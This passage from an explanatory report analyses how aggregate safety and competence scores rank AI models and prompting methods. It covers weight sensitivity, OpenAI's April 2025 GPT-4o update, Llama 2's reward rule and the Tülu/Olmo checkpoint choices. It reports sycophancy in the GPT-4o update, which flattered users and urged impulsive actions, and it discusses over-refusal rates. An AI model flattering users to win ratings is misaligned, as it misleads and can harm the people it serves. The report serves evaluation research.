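| Thought experiment | 0.136 | 0.647 | 0.224 | 0.392 | 0.296 |

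The same three methods took the top three places, in the same order, under all these rules and under a fourth that halved the weight of one competence test. The two methods that use examples each dominate the other eight on the two component scores, so any rule that rewards both qualities must rank one of them first. Role prompting comes third under a plain weighted sum unless safety has more than about 98.6 percent of the weight, when the thought-experiment method overtakes it.

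First place is less stable. In a weighted sum, the method with examples ranks first only if safety has more than 68 percent of the weight. It also took first place when Thomas and colleagues removed the best and worst of the 40 combinations of model and method, which changed the min-max scaling. But the gap between the two methods is small, much smaller than the uncertainty, so choosing the wrong one would probably make almost no difference.

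The ranking of the four models was less stable. GPT-4.1 stayed first whether safety counted a quarter as much as competence, the same, or four times as much. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from second to third to fourth as the weight on safety increased, because it scored higher on competence than DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but lower on safety.

GPT-4.1's lead partly depends on scaling. Averaged over the ten prompting methods, it complied with 41 percent of harmful requests (attack success) and refused 2 percent of harmless ones (over-refusal). Claude complied with 11 percent and refused 25 percent. A plain average of how often each model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones would put Claude ahead on safety, about 82 to 78. But over-refusal rates covered a range of 35 points, compared with 69 for attack success, so min-max scaling made each point of over-refusal count about twice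 as much. That put GPT-4.1 ahead on safety, 0.71 to 0.60. With unscaled safety scores, GPT-4.1 would still win overall when safety and competence count equally, but Claude would win when safety counts four times as much. Comparing the four merging rules doesn't show the effect of scaling, because they all use the same scaled safety score.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, found a similarly stable ranking of 13 models on financial tasks. Their score averages nine metrics, none of which measures safety. They left out each metric in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight, and replaced the average with the median. Each change swapped at most one pair of models (tau of at least 0.974), and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 remained the top three. Replacing the language model that judged the answers swapped two pairs (tau of 0.949).

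These tests made fairly small changes to the weights. GPT-5.4 scored highest on final-answer correctness, which has one ninth of the weight in the main score and at most one sixth in the alternative averages. If correctness had more than about 48 percent of the weight and the other metrics shared the rest equally, GPT-5.4 would overtake Opus. Someone who cares mainly about correct answers might reasonably choose such weights.

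### What makes a winner sensitive to the weights

In a weighted sum, the result depends on how large the leader's advantage is compared with how much the metrics disagree. Suppose the leader is ahead of a rival by L in the combined score. Let dᵢ be its lead on metric i, which is negative if the rival does better. Moving an amount δ of weight from metric i to metric j changes the lead to

L − δ(dᵢ − dⱼ).

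The rival therefore wins once δ exceeds L/(dᵢ − dⱼ), provided that much weight can be taken from metric i. With a smaller lead or a larger disagreement, a smaller shift in weight changes the winner. The table applies this to the published scores, starting from equal weights and moving weight between the two metrics that require the smallest shift.

| Comparison | Leader and runner-up | Weight that must move to swap them |
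|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust | Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 | 3 percentage points |
| ProMoral-Bench, prompting methods | Examples with reasoning and examples only | 18 percentage points |
| FinTrace | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No amount is enough |

Llama-2 leads GPT-3.5 by 2.3 points overall. It is 33 points ahead on avoiding toxic language and 46 points behind on machine ethics, so moving a tiny amount of weight from the first metric to the second cancels its lead. Opus does at least as well as Sonnet on all nine FinTrace metrics, so Sonnet cannot overtake it under any weighting. For third-place GPT-5.4 to overtake Opus, about 22 percentage points of weight would have to move from one metric to another, but each metric has only 11.

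A high correlation between metrics makes large disagreements less common, but a model with a narrow lead can still lose it when the weights change, as happened on the leaderboard. Larger tables also tend to have more models close to the top, which may be one reason the winner changed more easily among 4,576 models than among 13. Some published leads may be partly luck, because of the winner's curse.

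The number of times the winner changes does not show how much a wrong choice lowers the combined score. With 60 percent of the weight on robustness in DecodingTrust, choosing Llama-2 instead of GPT-4 would lower the score by only 2.2 points. With the weights that favour avoiding toxic language, choosing GPT-4 instead of Llama-2 would lower it by 12.2 points, yet each case counts as one change of winner. Reporting the loss alongside the count would help separate near-ties from choices that make a large difference.

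### What a fixed table leaves out

Re-scoring cannot show how a different score would have changed the candidates. The models in these tables came from many developers with different goals, and nobody produced them by repeatedly selecting on the scores tested here. In an iterated search, a change that lowers the result by 2 points in a fixed table could lead to a much larger difference later, or to none if the models selected under each score produce similar descendants.

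A log of a real search would be a better test if it included every candidate's separate metrics. Researchers could re-score the first round fairly, because its candidates did not depend on the selection score. They could also re-score later rounds until the alternative score picked a different parent. After that, the log contains only descendants of the original choice, so researchers would have to rerun the search to find out what the other parent would have produced.

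## What developers report about combined scores in deployed systems

A developer's own account of how it trained and chose a model is often the closest thing to a log of a real search. The search on an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint was an experiment, but a few developers have described their choices for models that people use. OpenAI described its choices after an update went wrong. Meta published the formula that combined its safety and helpfulness rewards, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published test scores for each stage of training.

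### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT uses several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these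 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In a made-up example, the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. The flattering answer wins once the ratings have a weight above one third. Testing changes separately can miss this problem, because two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight on user ratings would be harmless alone but would reverse the order together. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself.

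### Why the update passed its checks

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
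| Expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, so it had zero weight in the numbers OpenAI looked at. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because both included thumbs-up ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts such ratings.

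OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI did not use a formula to decide, but it let good metrics outweigh a concern that had not been quantified.

The remedies in the two accounts differ. The first is a promise to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which changes the balance of the reward. The second is closer to a gate: OpenAI committed to blocking launches over concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

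### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders could observe the behaviour and the rollback, but not the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as sycophantic and says that it endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI calls its diagnosis of the cause an early assessment, and neither account gives the reward weights, the test scores or the size of the A/B test. Neither account reports training the same update without the new reward and comparing the two models, which would be the obvious way to test the diagnosis.

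The accounts also leave some doubt about whether OpenAI's use of user ratings was new. The first says that OpenAI teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up ratings, as if this were normal practice, while the second calls the reward based on those ratings an addition. Both could be true if the company had previously used ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used such a reward, and he considered any use of the ratings risky.

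The testers' warning looks more decisive in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them. To judge how much a feeling of "slightly off" should count, we would need to know how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it published this account because one failed, and it chose what to disclose, so we have no comparison group. Its admission that it overrode its own testers is fairly credible because it had little to gain from inventing it.

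### Llama 2's switch between two rewards

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of chat models, gives an exact rule for combining safety and helpfulness in training. One reward model scores the safety of a response and another its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. For a response g to a prompt p, the combined reward is

R(g | p) = R_safety(g | p), if p is a flagged prompt or R_safety(g | p) < 0.15,

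R(g | p) = R_helpful(g | p), otherwise.

Flagged prompts are those Meta had marked as likely to draw out unsafe answers. The program then applies the logit function, ln(R / (1 − R)), which undoes the squeezing of scores into the range from 0 to 1. Next it *whitens* the results, which for a single reward normally means turning them into z-scores. These steps keep the order of the responses but set how strongly the reward counts against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

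The rule limits compensation because only one of the two scores counts for any response, as these made-up answers to an unflagged prompt show.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Helpful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unhelpful and unsafe | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Slightly less unhelpful, and safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

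The last response dominates the third but gets a lower reward, which could not happen with a weighted sum with positive weights. The rule in effect treats 0.14 from the safety model as worth more than 0.10 from the helpfulness model, although the two models measure different things. This matters only when answers are very unhelpful, so it may have been rare in practice.

The threshold's accuracy is a larger limitation. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses. An unsafe answer that scores above the threshold receives its full helpfulness score unless the prompt is flagged. On flagged prompts, helpfulness has no weight, so a blunt refusal receives the same score as a useful answer that is equally safe by the safety metric.

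The rule also blocks compensation only within a single response. Training still maximizes the average reward over all prompts, so a gain in helpfulness on ordinary prompts can outweigh a small loss of safety on flagged ones. The proportion of flagged prompts in the training data therefore acts as a safety weight.

In each of five rounds, Meta first compared versions of the model using scores from its latest reward models, and later had people evaluate the major versions. The same reward models supplied both the training reward and the first selection score. As a check, Meta also used a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign of divergence. When GPT-4 was the judge, the final model beat ChatGPT more than 60 percent of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's own reward models gave it.

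The third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems. The scores did not show this decline, but the team noticed it by reading the model's answers. Meta had trained that version only on samples from the second. In response, it also trained on the best samples from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures.

### Safety as one twelfth of an average

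The Allen Institute's open reports give enough detail to calculate how much safety counted in a model's overall score. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Their overall score is a plain average of 12 entries. Eleven are benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, and the twelfth is an average of six safety tests. Safety therefore has 8.3 percent of the weight, and each safety test has 1.4 percent. Coding has twice as much weight as safety because two versions of the same coding test count separately.

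At these weights, a model can lose 11 points on safety and keep the same overall score if it gains an average of 1 point on the other benchmarks.

Training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers; direct preference optimization (DPO); and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Between the first stage and the last, the smaller model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5 while its overall average rose from 60.6 to 65.1. A gain of 22.1 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, would have offset the drop in safety almost three times over.

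Lambert and colleagues also used the average to choose among training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the larger model, three runs of supervised fine-tuning averaged 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. The best and worst runs differ by 2.6 points, which is as much as a 31-point difference in safety alone would change the average. Random variation between runs could therefore easily have outweighed a serious difference in safety, but the team published only the averages for these runs, so we can't tell whether it did.

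Even a small weight on safety can change the ranking when models differ a lot on safety. Among the largest models the team tested, DeepSeek V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 79.0 to 78.1 when safety was left out of the average. With safety included as one of ten scores, Llama leads by 79.0 to 78.3. That result is calculated from the individual scores, which do not match DeepSeek's published average of 75.9. Any safety weight above about 6 percent puts Llama ahead.

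In another case, removing the safety data from supervised fine-tuning lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and left the other skills roughly the same, or slightly worse on average. Keeping the data was therefore better under any positive weights.

The team kept a second set of benchmarks that it did not look at during development, to check whether its decisions had overfitted to the first set. The second set covered every skill except safety, so an inflated safety score would have been harder to detect than an inflated mathematics score.

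### How the Olmo team chose its checkpoints

The institute's later models are mainly Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which reason at length first. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain how they chose the final Instruct checkpoint after reinforcement learning.

1. They ranked the checkpoints by average score.
2. In a tie, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers do not help, so as not to favour long-winded models.
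3. They tried out the leading models in conversation, which they call a "vibe test", to find faults that the benchmarks might miss.

In describing this choice, they do not say whether the average includes safety. If all 20 entries in the Instruct results counted equally, safety would have 5 percent of the weight, less than in *Tülu 3*. It may have had no weight, because the published list of benchmarks in the chat evaluation suite contains no safety test, although the results tables include a safety row.

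The averages that Ettinger and colleagues reported while choosing training data for the Instruct models covered eight capability tests and gave safety no weight. Adding safety data to a basic mixture lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the nine mixtures tested, mainly because coding and instruction-following scores fell. An automated search ranking by this average would have rejected the safety data. The team kept it, and about 5 percent of the final prompts for supervised fine-tuning came from safety datasets. If safety had been a ninth test with equal weight, the safety data would have had to raise the safety score by 15.8 points to keep the average from falling. Similar data raised the safety score by 18.4 points in *Tülu 3*, so including safety in the average might have been enough for the search to keep the data.

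The team also found that the model with the highest scores after DPO was not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Limiting answer length during DPO lowered scores on some benchmarks, particularly in mathematics, but people who tried the resulting model almost always preferred it. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model also performed better if it had started from this length-limited version, which a search that kept only the top scorer after DPO would have discarded. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that it made better use of the limited answer length during reinforcement learning.

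The results for each stage provide a rough test of how much the safety weight matters. In each cell below, the first number is the plain average of all the tests except safety, and the second is the safety score. The last column gives the safety weight above which an earlier stage would beat the final model.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final | Final model wins up to a safety weight of |
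|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 57.6 / 93.1 | 62.6 / 87.2 | 63.2 / 85.5 | 26% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 70.6 / 94.4 | 75.0 / 89.0 | 75.1 / 88.3 | 13% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 40.7 / 89.5 | 47.9 / 89.9 | 51.5 / 87.6 | 61% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 50.0 / 92.1 | 59.9 / 88.9 | 65.0 / 89.5 | 85% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 61.9 / 65.8 | 64.1 / 67.7 | 66.9 / 70.7 | Any weight below 100% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 70.0 / 64.8 | 72.1 / 65.3 | 75.9 / 83.6 | Any weight below 100% |

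Because these stages are successive, the developers were not necessarily choosing among them, but they could have released the model from any stage. A team that gave safety half the weight would have preferred the first-stage model for Tülu, but for Olmo it would have made the same choice as a team that ignored safety. The larger Think model's safety score rose by almost 15 points when the developers extended its reinforcement learning, even though the training data had no safety category. The general chat data, part of which came from the *Tülu 3* collection, may have included some safety prompts.

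The last column is only as reliable as the safety score it is based on, and an outside test of the 7B Olmo checkpoints found different results. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the share of unsafe answers on the SORRY-Bench and AILuminate benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
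| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO increased the share of unsafe answers for both the Think and Instruct models, although the developers' safety score rose slightly for both at that stage. The final Think model, which looks safest in the developers' results, was safer than its first stage on one outside benchmark and less safe on the other. These tests differ, so their results need not agree. But on AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as the first-stage model, while the developers' safety score fell by only 1.9 points. With a weight of one twentieth, that fall would have lowered the overall average by about 0.1 points.
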